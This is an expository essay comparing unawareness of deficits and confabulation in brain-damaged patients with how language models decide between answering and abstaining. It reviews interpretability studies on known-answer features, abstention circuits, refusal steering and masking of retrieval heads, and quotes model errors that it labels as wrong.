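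According to Hulbig, using magnetic stimulation to disrupt the side of the prefrontal cortex makes people worse at judging their own performance without impairing the performance itself. In early dementia, memory can decline while patients still judge it fairly well. The ability to monitor one's performance therefore seems at least partly separate from the ability being monitored. Researchers disagree about how this monitoring works and how it fails.

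### A failed comparison

One theory, by the neurologist Kenneth Heilman and colleagues, is that patients do not notice their paralysis when a stroke removes their intention to move. Planning a movement normally creates an expectation of how the limb will move, which the brain compares with feedback from the limb. If the arm stays still, the person experiences the mismatch as paralysis. Without an intention to move, the brain forms no expectation, so there is no mismatch for the person to notice.

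Both halves of the brain send signals to the chest muscles, so these muscles should tighten when a person tries to move a paralysed arm. If unaware patients have no intention to move the arm, as the theory holds, the muscles should not tighten. Vocat and colleagues recount that researchers recorded no tightening in one patient who was unaware of his paralysis. In another unaware patient, however, the muscles became active when the patient imagined moving both arms. A missing intention may therefore explain some cases, but probably not all.

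The comparison could also fail because feedback is missing. At three days, the best predictor of unawareness in Vocat and colleagues' patients was loss of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. At one week, neglect and disorientation mattered more. With a few exceptions, patients with both proprioceptive loss and neglect were unaware more often than patients with only one or neither.

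Direct evidence of failure often does little to change what patients believe they can do. Vocat and colleagues had patients rate how well they could do tasks such as opening a bottle, both before and after attempting them. Three days after the stroke, 69% overestimated themselves before trying and 54% still did so just afterwards. None overestimated what the healthy hand could do alone.

### An outdated self-image

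The Cognitive Awareness Model, developed mainly for Alzheimer's disease, adds a store of knowledge about oneself. A comparator checks current performance against this store, and the result should update it. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, describe three ways in which this can break down:

- In primary anosognosia, information about performance doesn't reach awareness properly.
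- In executive anosognosia, the monitoring that should detect poor performance is impaired.
- In mnemonic anosognosia, the patient notices a failure but does not retain it, so the self-image stays as it was before the illness.

Lenzoni and colleagues consider the mnemonic type the main one in Alzheimer's disease and call its result the "petrified self". Their best evidence comes from a study in which patients estimated their own memory before a test, just after it and an hour later. The estimates became more accurate just after the test but returned to their earlier level within an hour. The patients had evidently noticed how badly they did, which a failure of self-monitoring alone would not explain.

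In *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, Andrade, Guieysse and colleagues (2023) put the main fault earlier, in the detection of errors. They followed 51 people with normal cognition whose brains contained amyloid, a protein linked to the disease. While participants took a word-memory test, the researchers measured an electrical brain response that normally accompanies awareness of an error. Over five years, this response weakened in the 15 people who developed Alzheimer's disease and strengthened in the 36 who did not. The 15 also became less aware of their cognitive difficulties. This is a correlation in a small sample, and the disease damages many things at once. The finding is compatible with the one-hour relapse if both faults occur, perhaps in different patients or at different stages.

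### Two faults instead of one

Some patients are aware of their deficit, so the deficit alone can't explain why others are not. Two-factor theories therefore propose two faults, one that gives rise to a false belief and another that stops the patient from rejecting it. The philosopher William Hirstein proposed a similar two-stage account of confabulation in *Brain Fiction* (2005). First, a faulty perception or memory produces a claim without good grounds. Then the processes that should check the claim, which Hirstein places largely in the frontal lobes, fail to stop it. Henry's case fits this account. He retrieved "four months" and did not reject it, even when he remembered his grown children.

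The patient JC also fits this theory. Besides the damage to his visual areas, he had large lesions in the right frontal and parietal lobes. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues suggest that the visual damage caused his blindness and the frontal and parietal damage left him unable to recognise it. But they could examine his thinking only informally, and a single patient with such extensive damage would fit many theories.

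Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023) looked for the location of the second fault in a larger study, *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*. They collected 267 lesion locations from patients with vision loss or weakness, some of whom were unaware of it. Lesions that cause unawareness lie in many places, so the researchers looked at what those places were connected to. They used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls together with each lesion site. They then compared the networks of patients who were aware of their deficit with those of patients who were not.

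Unawareness of blindness involved connections to visual association areas and the posterior cingulate, while unawareness of weakness involved the insula, the supplementary motor area and the anterior cingulate. Both also involved connections to the hippocampus and the precuneus, which have a role in memory. In a hospital press release, Neuroscience News' *Unmasking Anosognosia*, Kletenik suggests that memory matters because, to recognise a deficit, a person has to compare current input with what they remember and then update their knowledge of what they can do.

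That explanation is plausible and close to the Cognitive Awareness Model, but the study doesn't test it. Its data on connections come from healthy brains, and a connection to the hippocampus does not show that a memory process failed. Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, also found damage specific to each deficit plus a shared part, but they locate the shared part in frontal and parietal networks for attention and motor control. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, a study of 174 patients, links unawareness of paralysis to three systems: one for planning movement, one for emotion and memory, and one for attention. The studies agree that unawareness involves more than the loss of the function itself, but they don't agree on a single site for a monitor, and there may not be one.

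### Strategic retrieval and reality filtering

Two further theories concern false memories in particular. Moscovitch, later with Asaf Gilboa, attributes them to a failure of strategic retrieval. Some memories come to mind automatically when a cue is good enough, as when someone asks your sister's name. Others require a search, and you have to check whether the result answers the question and fits everything else you know. On this account, confabulation occurs when a search or a cue brings up the wrong memory and the patient states it without checking it properly.

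The theory also accounts for the most common error of confabulating patients, which according to Moscovitch is to give no answer or a very sparse one. This happens when the cue is too weak and the patient doesn't start a search. Nahum and colleagues cite further support for the theory from studies in which confabulating patients added more wrong details than others when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories. A confused sense of when things happened in one's own life doesn't easily explain such errors.

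Armin Schnider, a co-author of *Forms of confabulation*, has a narrower theory about patients who act on their confabulations. He proposes that a region at the base of the frontal lobes normally separates memories that apply to the present from those that do not, within about 300 milliseconds of a memory being evoked. When this "reality filtering" fails, an old routine such as going to work seems to the patient to apply today.

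To test it, patients look at a long series of pictures and indicate which ones they have already seen in that series. Up to an hour later they see the same pictures in a different order, again with repeats, and must ignore anything they remember only from the earlier session. Researchers score the confusion as

confusion = (false alarms ÷ hits in session 2) − (false alarms ÷ hits in session 1)

Suppose a patient correctly spots 30 repeats in each session but wrongly reports 3 repeats in the first and 18 in the second. The score is 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. The patient recognises pictures well enough but can't tell whether a memory comes from the current session.

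In Nahum and colleagues' study, the patients who acted on their confabulations averaged 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the other amnesic patients. On a task that required them to drop a prediction once it stopped coming true, they kept the old prediction 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. These differences are large, but the group had only ten patients. False answers to a questionnaire were more closely related to mental flexibility than to reality filtering. Mental flexibility was measured by how much patients slowed down when a task required switching between numbers and letters. Acting on a false memory and giving a false answer may therefore have partly different causes.

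### Do patients fill gaps?

An old explanation of confabulation is that patients invent answers to hide gaps in their memory. Researchers can test this by asking patients questions whose correct answer is "I don't know".

Nahum and colleagues asked 25 of their patients about 15 things that do not exist, mixed with 15 that do. For example, they asked who Princess Lolita was, where Bleumont was and what a watercove was. Nobody could know the answers to such questions, so patients with a general urge to fill gaps in their knowledge should have invented many. Only five of the 25 patients invented any answers, and the average was 0.6 out of 15. The patients who acted on their confabulations did not invent significantly more than the others.

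A second questionnaire showed an even clearer contrast. All 19 patients who took it confabulated at least once, mostly about their own lives or about where they were and when. But they confabulated so rarely on questions that called for "I don't know" that the researchers didn't analyse those answers separately. On a similar test, Belli and colleagues' two patients answered all 30 such questions correctly, though one of them, A.R., confabulated on five other questions.

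Some evidence supports gap-filling. Moscovitch notes that some patients with aphasia, a language disorder, will define nonsense words. In Nahum and colleagues' data, patients who invented more answers about non-existent things also confabulated more on the other questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. Only 15 patients had scores on both, and just four of them had invented anything, so the correlation depends heavily on a few people. Still, most of these patients could say "I don't know" when a question brought nothing to mind. Confabulation was far more common when a question concerned something familiar, such as a marriage or a job, and could bring up a wrong memory.

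This resembles the earlier prediction that a language model which loses an answer but keeps its known-answer signal will confabulate about familiar names and not about unknown ones. The resemblance suggests that tests with made-up names can miss the problem entirely, in patients or in models, although it doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same.

### Motivated denial

Patients may know about their deficit at some level but be unable to bear it. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* summarises the best-known version of this explanation, by Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn, who regarded unawareness as an unconscious defence against distress. They interviewed relatives and found that patients with anosognosia were more likely than patients who were aware of their deficits to have coped by denial before they fell ill.

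Vocat and colleagues list several observations that count against psychological defence as the main cause of unawareness. Paralysis from nerve damage outside the brain is just as distressing, but almost never comes with unawareness. Some patients deny one deficit and admit another. Stimulating the balance organs of the inner ear can briefly make the denial disappear, which would be odd if it were purely a defence. Several later studies did not find that unaware patients had a typical personality before the deficit, and in Vocat and colleagues' own patients, neither optimism nor mood predicted unawareness.

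Emotion may still play a part. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, induced positive and negative feelings in patients who were unaware of their paralysis. Negative feelings improved awareness but positive ones did not. Some patients also show signs of hidden knowledge. One may deny being paralysed but stay in bed, while another admits the paralysis but acts as if it did not exist. What patients say is therefore an incomplete guide to what their brains have registered. Patients with hidden knowledge need not have a motive for hiding it, since the signal may simply fail to reach speech.

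### The comparison with language models

Researchers who apply these clinical terms to language models mostly make modest claims. Smith, Greaves and Panch call neuroanatomy a metaphor in their paper's subtitle, and de Boer and colleagues limit the comparison to observable behaviour. The behaviour is similar. Henry's claim that his children were adopted has the same form as a chatbot's explanation of an earlier mistake, and a model that describes an image nobody attached sounds rather like a patient with Anton's syndrome.

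In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject the word "confabulation" because it suggests that something unusual happens when a model produces a falsehood. They argue that the model predicts the next token in the same way whether the result is true or false. This is a good objection to using the word for every error, but it is weaker when researchers have switched off a component or damaged a model to imitate aphasia, because part of the model's normal processing is then missing.

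Of everything in these studies, the method carries over best to language models. An ability and the process that monitors it can fail separately, so researchers should test them separately and compare damaged systems that report the fault with damaged systems that do not. Patients who report one deficit can fail to report another, and the same may be true of models. Since patients can also show in their behaviour what they deny in words, it makes sense to look for signs of a fault inside a model as well as in its text.

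Much of the explanation for patients' unawareness does not carry over to language models. Loss of feedback from the limbs predicts unawareness of paralysis, but a text model has no limbs. Weinstein and Kahn's theory treats denial as a defence against distress, so it applies only to someone who would suffer from knowing the truth. Scoring rules used in training can favour guessing, but that is not a defence against distress. Patients often recover awareness within days or weeks as the brain heals and experience accumulates, whereas a model with a disabled component stays the same unless somebody changes it. A patient's self-image comes from a lifetime of experience and normally keeps changing. A model may have learned from its training text to describe itself as able to read files or do arithmetic, but its weights don't update while it runs, so even an undamaged model would not revise that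 description after a failure.

The most important difference between these patients and language models is that a model may never have had a working monitor to detect the loss of an ability. Most people notice when they go blind, so when a patient does not, it is reasonable to look for a second fault. If training never produced a monitor in the model, losing the ability may be enough by itself, and the model would normally fail without reporting it.

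## Experiments on how models decide between answering and abstaining

Even without a dedicated monitor, a language model often declines to answer questions about people who don't exist, so its internal activity must differ between these questions and ones it can answer. In the earlier scheme, this difference comes from a known-answer signal that responds to a familiar name whether or not the fact is available. Researchers have looked for such a signal mostly in undamaged models.

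### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism for deciding between answering and abstaining in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. It uses a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, who trained a substitute that approximates a model's MLP blocks but is easier to interpret. The substitute consists of features, patterns of internal activity that researchers can tie to a concept such as a familiar name. For a single prompt, researchers can trace which features strengthen or weaken others and how they affect the next token.

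The researchers gave Haiku the opening of a sentence with a name unfamiliar to the model, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and Haiku continued with "pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and replied that it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name. The weights were the same both times, so the chat format must have caused the different response.

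The tracing suggests the following sequence in a chat:

1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the reply towards an apology. They appear to be active by default, whatever the question.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. These also seem to be active by default.
3. If the name is familiar, features tied to that person activate "known answer" features.
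4. The known-answer features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, which leaves the model free to answer.

The third step did not happen when the user asked about Batkin. Other features still pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, but the features pushing it towards an apology were stronger. When the user asked about Michael Jordan, the known-answer features became active, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

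The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity. When they boosted the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. The boost gave Haiku no new information about Batkin, so the known-answer signal alone was enough to make it invent an answer instead of abstaining. When they inhibited the same features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

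The result for Jordan is weaker than the one for Batkin. If only the known-answer signal held back abstention, as in the three-part scheme sketched earlier, Haiku should have regularly declined to answer. Activating the "unknown name" features also failed to make it abstain about Jordan. The researchers had to change the features far more than they normally vary to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

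### A familiar name with a missing fact

The researchers also asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku said it could not confidently name one.

Several of the known-answer features were active on the Karpathy question, though less strongly than for Jordan, and none were active on the Batson question. Haiku abstained on the Karpathy question when the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, and it made up an answer to the Batson question when they boosted the features.

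Karpathy's case resembles a lost ability more closely than Batkin's does, because the name is familiar and only the requested fact is missing. The known-answer features seem to have responded to the name, not to whether Haiku could retrieve a paper. A model that had known Karpathy's papers and lost access to them might behave the same way. But this is one example from one model, and it did not involve removing a fact the model had known.

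### Known and unknown names in other models

*Do I know this entity?*, by Javier Ferrando and three co-authors, found a similar mechanism before the Haiku study, in Google's open model Gemma 2. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. It found features for known and unknown entities, and showed that they affect whether the model treats a question as one it can answer. According to Kazei's summary, the features for known entities suppress refusals.

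In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) found a related effect in Llama 3 8B. They asked it about real and invented things in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and diseases. They used the celebrity questions to find the direction in the model's internal activity that best separated real people from invented ones, then steered the model along this direction on questions from the other categories.

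Without steering, the model described the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", an invented disease, as headaches, facial pain and numbness. With steering, it replied that no such disorder exists. Stronger steering generally reduced confabulation across the categories, and at moderate strengths the model still answered most questions about real things. At extreme strengths, it failed to recognise real things as well.

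Ardoin and colleagues also trained a classifier on questions that mention a name but require no knowledge about it, such as "What is the last letter of 'Marie Curie'?" This classifier performed close to chance on the ordinary questions. The direction therefore seems to depend on whether the question calls for knowledge about the named thing, not just on whether the name is familiar.

The study reports the same pattern in two Qwen2.5 models and in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which isn't a transformer. This supports the idea that models carry a usable known-or-unknown signal, but it doesn't replicate the Haiku circuit, because the study didn't trace a default response and its suppression. Its questions were also only about well-known or invented things, so it didn't test cases like Karpathy's, in which the model knows the name but not the requested fact.

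### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen and colleagues looked in their ten open models for the components behind the decision to answer or abstain. They measured this decision with the margin introduced earlier, the highest logit of an answering token minus the highest logit of an abstaining one. Seventeen tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", count as abstaining, and all other tokens in the vocabulary count as answering.

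They used three sets of questions, each with a different reason why some questions have no answer. Averaged over the ten models, the margins gave these error rates:

| Question set | Why a question is unanswerable | Favoured answering an unanswerable question | Favoured abstaining on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The supplied passage doesn't contain it | 39% | 22% |
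| MuSiQue | A document needed for one step is missing | 10% | 42% |

The MuSiQue questions are the most similar to a missing input, because the reasoning has a gap and the prompt contains no sign of it. The models handled these questions better than the other unanswerable ones, but they also leaned towards abstaining on 42% of the MuSiQue questions they could have answered. Some of their apparent success may therefore come from a general tendency to abstain on complicated questions.

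Because components add to the internal state, the margin is approximately a sum as well:

margin = constant + contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …

A positive contribution favours answering over abstaining. In one example, Llama 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. One MLP block contributed +8.27 and the final margin was +7.94, so everything else together slightly favoured abstaining. The model replied that data sharing and patient engagement can improve monitoring. This answer is vague rather than clearly false, but the test counts any substantive answer to such a question as a mistake.

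### Finding the components that matter

To find the components that affect the decision, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the gates, in three steps:

1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they continued the adjustment with added pressure to open every gate. They labelled components whose gates stayed closed "abstention-promoting".
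3. Starting again from the result of the first step, they added pressure to close every gate. They labelled components whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting".

Components that only followed the pressure were irrelevant to the decision. The researchers repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept the components that received the same label in at least eight runs. They call this group the Commit-Abstain Circuit, and it contained 2% to 12% of a model's components.

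The two labels are easy to misread because they don't show whether a component favours answering or abstaining. A gate opens, marking the component as commitment-promoting, when the component's contribution to the margin is higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. It closes in the opposite case, marking the component as abstention-promoting. The paper gives the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The procedure labels it abstention-promoting even though it favours answering in both cases. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones counts as commitment-promoting, even though its only effect is to encourage abstention where abstention is right.

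The timing of the decision does not depend on these labels. Nguyen and colleagues added up the contributions layer by layer for unanswerable questions. Support for answering grew through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to abstain or to answer. When it abstained, the total then fell sharply below zero. When it answered, support kept growing until about 90% of the way through the layers and then dropped too little to change the outcome. Abstention in these models therefore looks like a late correction to a process that had favoured answering.

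### What happens when the components are removed

Nguyen and colleagues then removed each group of components and counted how often the sign of the margin changed. They also measured separation, the share of answerable–unanswerable pairs in which the answerable question has the higher margin (50% is chance). The table gives averages over the ten models:

| Components removed | From abstaining to answering | From answering to abstaining | Change in separation |
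|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% of questions | 7.8% of questions | −3 points |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% of questions | 3.4% of questions | −17 points |

The results differ widely between models, although the average in the first row suggests that these components hold answers back. Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini account for most of the effect, with 53% and 45% of questions moving towards answering. Without these two models, an average of about 9% of questions moved in each direction. In four of the ten models, more questions moved towards abstaining than towards answering.

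The second row is more relevant to disabled abilities. Removing the components that support a model's answers shifted models towards answering on average, and nine of the ten moved at least slightly in that direction. In Llama 8B, 60% of all questions switched from abstaining to answering and almost none switched the other way. The intact model had favoured abstaining on roughly 62% of questions, so almost all of its abstentions must have become answers. The exception was Gemma 4B, where 12.5% of questions moved towards abstaining and 7.3% towards answering.

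The models also became worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In Qwen 4B, separation fell from 73% to 40%, which is worse than chance. Removing the same number of other, randomly chosen components lowered separation by only about 7 points on average, so general damage doesn't fully explain the loss.

The labels may partly explain this result. Some "commitment-promoting" components may work by lowering the margin on unanswerable questions, so removing them would also remove something that led the model to abstain. In that case, the experiment damaged the models' ability to recognise unanswerable questions as well as their support for answers. Either way, removing these components did not make most models fall back on abstaining.

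It is less clear that the damaged models would have confabulated. Any token outside the list of 17 counts as answering, even if it begins off-task text or gibberish. In intact models, the sign of the margin nearly always matched what the model then wrote, but this may not hold in models missing dozens of components. Someone would have to read the damaged models' full replies to tell confabulation from breakdown.

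The same problem affects a test in which the researchers multiplied the output of individual components. Amplifying abstention-promoting components by factors of up to three reduced wrongful answering from about 30% to 20% but increased wrongful abstention. At a factor of 1,000, wrongful answering returned to near its original rate in eight of the ten models. Amplifying commitment-promoting components by the same factor nearly eliminated wrongful abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention-promoting components are too weak to guarantee abstention by themselves. But the results at moderate factors are better evidence, because such extreme amplification leaves the rest of the internal state with almost no influence, and if the output becomes meaningless, the measure will usually count it as an answer.

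### A classifier that reads the circuit

If abstention often fails because late corrections are too weak, the model may still contain the information it needs to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network on the contribution of each component in the circuit, plus a few summary figures. The network estimates the probability that a question is answerable and abstains if that probability is too low.

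A network trained on the contributions of the circuit's components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the model's own margin. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of network trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit averaged about 69% accuracy. A simple weighted sum of the circuit's contributions achieved most of the improvement.

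The model's final margin can hide useful information. In one example, Ministral 3B was given a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and was asked whose key figures had returned to parliament. The circuit's components contributed −5.22 in total, a clear push towards abstaining, but the rest of the model brought the margin up to +1.37. The model replied that Labour's key figures had not returned. The classifier, which was given the separate contributions, favoured abstaining.

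The method also worked on two question sets that the classifier was not trained on, where it improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points, and on two larger models with 27 and 35 billion weights. Engineers could use internal signals like these as an alarm if the fault leaves them intact.

This last condition is untested. Nguyen and colleagues state that they studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones, which is where a lost ability would show up. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of unanswerable questions, and they did not compare it with a method that used only the question's wording. It may therefore rely partly on cues in the question, such as a typical way of phrasing unsolved problems.

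### Qwen3-1.7B, a model that answers by default

Kazei measured how much such cues can explain. A classifier using Qwen3-1.7B's internal state just before the first token distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers 89.4% of the time. A classifier using only the text of the question did so 82.0% of the time. The internal state adds information, but the question's wording accounts for much of the first classifier's accuracy.

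The direction used in Kazei's steering experiment comes from a classifier of this kind. Kazei took 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, 30 it had refused and 30 it had answered correctly. The two push columns below show the results for pushes of 1.2 and 0.9 times the typical size of the internal state.

| Original reply | What Kazei measured | Pushed away from refusal | No push | Pushed towards refusal |
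|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Begins like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong | Becomes a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Stays correct | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Since the push away from refusal mostly produced wrong answers, the refusals had not been hiding facts that the model knew.

Jacques Audiard directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*. When asked who directed it, the model originally named Luis Llosa. After the push towards refusal, it began with "As of 2024", a typical opening for a refusal, but then named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

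Kazei tested whether the push did more than affect the first word by forcing the model to begin with "As" without changing its internal state. This turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals, about as many as the push did. Forcing the model to begin with "No" turned 27% into refusals. So the push apparently did little more than change the opening, and the direction probably doesn't represent a judgment about whether the model knows the answer.

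The grader, which was Qwen3-1.7B itself, also counted some wrong answers as refusals. For example, when asked about the US attorney general in February 2025, the model falsely replied that there was none at that date. A stricter grader with web search classified 38 of the model's 147 refusals as wrong answers.

Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to search for one that marks confabulation. Refusals had several distinctive features, linked to apologetic, polite or official language, and one of them produced the opening "As". Wrong answers had no comparable features, and the ones most associated with them concerned the topic, phrasing or format of an attempted answer. Kazei concludes that when this model confabulates, it is going through its ordinary process of answering without the fact it needs.

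If that is right, a model that confabulates because of damage might have much the same internal states as one that is answering normally, and a search for a "confabulation signal" could find nothing. But the evidence is limited. The sparse autoencoder was made for an earlier version of the model, before its training as an assistant, and it captured only about half of the variation in the internal states, so it could have missed a signal in the other half.

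The study's other weaknesses are its single author, its steering groups of only 30 questions each, and errors in its answer key. An automated check, which was not itself verified, flagged 22 of the 400 questions about recent events for wrong answers or false premises. However, random directions of the same size had little effect at moderate strengths, which suggests that the steering results aren't just a side effect of disturbing the model. A similar experiment on Gemma 2 2B also worked, turning 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals at moderate strengths. The experiment on Llama 3.2 3B had only 12 suitable wrong answers, and the push was far too large for a clear result.

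### Which behaviour is the default

Haiku appears to abstain unless it recognises something, whereas Qwen3-1.7B appears to answer unless something triggers a refusal. The strongest evidence for this in Qwen is that it refused only questions about events after its training, even though it got 156 of the 296 questions about earlier events wrong.

Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. The Haiku study offers some support, since the same model guessed "pickleball" when completing a sentence but abstained in a chat. On PopQA, a set of general factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%.

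Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it tends to answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such training. Llama's training may have affected more than its tendency to refuse. Its internal state before the first token was 24.9 percentage points better than the question's text at predicting whether its PopQA answer would be correct. The advantage was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so model size does not explain the gap. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left out the refusals.

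This suggests that a model trained on its own mistakes might develop a signal that tracks whether an answer is available, rather than just whether a question looks familiar. Such a signal would be more useful after damage. But Llama and Qwen differ in many ways besides this training stage, and Kazei notes that a proper test would vary the training within one model family.

The same model can also favour answering on one task and abstaining on another. In the data from Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 8B favoured abstaining on 74% of the answerable MuSiQue questions but only 34% of the answerable SQuAD ones. This is consistent with the early build-up towards answering that they found in all ten models, because how often later layers overturn it can vary. "The default" is therefore best understood as a tendency of a particular model in a particular setting. Most of the models in these studies are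 small, and Haiku is an older model, so current frontier models may have different tendencies.

### Facts never learned and abilities lost

Most of the abstentions in these experiments were on questions about things the models had never known, such as an unfamiliar person, an unsolved problem or an event after training. A question that requires a lost ability may contain no sign that the model can no longer answer it.

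The Haiku circuit makes the earlier predictions about the location of damage more specific. Destroying the features tied to Michael Jordan should also turn off the known-answer features, so the model would treat Jordan like Batkin. Breaking only a later link between Jordan and basketball should leave those features active, and the model would probably name another sport. A model like Qwen3-1.7B would probably make up an answer in both cases, because a question about Jordan contains no date to trigger a refusal.

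None of the studies tested these predictions directly. The Haiku researchers changed the known-answer signal but left the link to basketball in place. Nguyen and colleagues removed components, but measured whether the model leaned towards answering, not whether the answer was right. Kazei's push changed how a reply began without removing any knowledge. A direct test would have to disable an ability the model had been shown to have, ask the same question again and examine the full reply.

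## Experiments that switch off a working part of a model

Several research groups have disabled an ability that a model clearly had and then published some of its replies. The clearest cases involve copying from a document, because the right answer is in the prompt and readers can check the reply against it.

### Retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues, whose damaged model gave the answer about healing potions, wanted to find the attention heads that copy information from a passage. They hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence. In one test, the hidden sentence claimed that the best thing to do in San Francisco, when the weather is sunny, is to have a sandwich in Dolores Park.

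While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token comes from the hidden sentence and the head is attending to it more than to anything else in the input. The head's score is

retrieval score = tokens the head copied ÷ tokens in the hidden sentence

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model and called heads with an average above 0.1 retrieval heads, which made up only 3% to 6% of all heads.

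They then masked (switched off) the 20 highest-scoring of the 1,024 heads in a version of Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on the hidden-sentence test was 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when they masked 20 random heads. Instead of the sandwich in the park, the damaged model recommended going to the beach. This is an early result on an old model, but the basic pattern held in the other model families they tested.

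The errors changed as more heads were masked. At first the model retrieved only part of the sentence, such as the park and the sunny day but not the sandwich. Later it increasingly invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. The partial answers may be harder to catch, since everything in them is in the document.

The Golden Gate Bridge answer is consistent with the model giving its next most likely answer when it loses the evidence, because people who had not read the document would be likely to give that answer too. Wu and colleagues didn't publish the token probabilities that would confirm this. They found that when a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first few tokens of the input, which contribute little to the output. A researcher looking inside the model could therefore see that retrieval had failed, even though there was no mention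 of it in the reply.

Masking also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When Mistral 7B wrote out its reasoning, it scored 45.1% with no heads masked, 21.3% with 100 random heads masked and 2.0% with 100 retrieval heads masked. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, which makes 540 metres. The damaged model wrote a numbered solution with "6 (sessions in a week)" and one sprint per session, and got 360 metres. In another, it left a shopper's shoes out of the bill. Both solutions look like ordinary careful working, but they use wrong or incomplete information from the question.

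Not every reply was this fluent. When asked about a fictional desert with glowing sands, a model with 100 masked heads wrote that gnomes believe the sand of a cavern region is "a key to D Vixen". This reply is closer to off-task output or breakdown than to a believable false answer.

Masking 100 retrieval heads only lowered Mistral's score from 57.0% to 54.0% on multiple-choice questions that it answered from memory, without written reasoning. The masking removed access to the prompt but left most general knowledge in place. This is roughly the case in which a model loses the content but keeps the rest of the answering process, and the printed replies fit the prediction that such a model will confabulate.

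### Causing errors on purpose

A later method relies on these errors. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, run an intact model and a copy with masked retrieval heads on the same prompt, then favour the tokens that the intact model rates higher than the damaged one does:

score of a token = (1 + α) × log(probability in the intact model) − α × log(probability in the masked model)

The number α sets how strongly the damaged model counts. In one version it rises when the intact model is less certain.

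Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model is asked about the contract from the first example and gives London 52%, Lisbon 42% and the opening of "I can't find it" 6%. Masking lowers Lisbon's logit by 2 and leaves the other two logits unchanged. With α = 1, the combined score gives Lisbon 84%, London 14% and the refusal under 2%. Lisbon gains because its logit depended on the heads that read the document.

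The method therefore needs a damaged model that keeps giving wrong answers. If masking made the model more likely to say it couldn't find the city, the formula would make those same words less likely in the corrected reply.

Gema and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, which replaces the true answer in a passage with a false one and requires the model to follow the passage. The method raised Llama 3 8B's score from 60.6% to 66.1%. In the example they print, the model with ten masked heads gives a wrong answer. A wrong answer on this test could be a true fact that the model remembers, because only the answer in the altered passage counts as correct.

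Their results also include refusal rates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The intact model refused 43.9% of the time, and one version of the corrected model refused 41.7%, with almost no change in truthfulness. In the results table, the lower figure counts as better. This is reasonable when a model refuses too much, but it is another case of scoring that favours answering over refusing.

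### Artificial aphasia

Other researchers borrow their tests from neurology. Clinicians classify aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage, by the errors patients make. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and lacks small grammatical words, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but carries little meaning.

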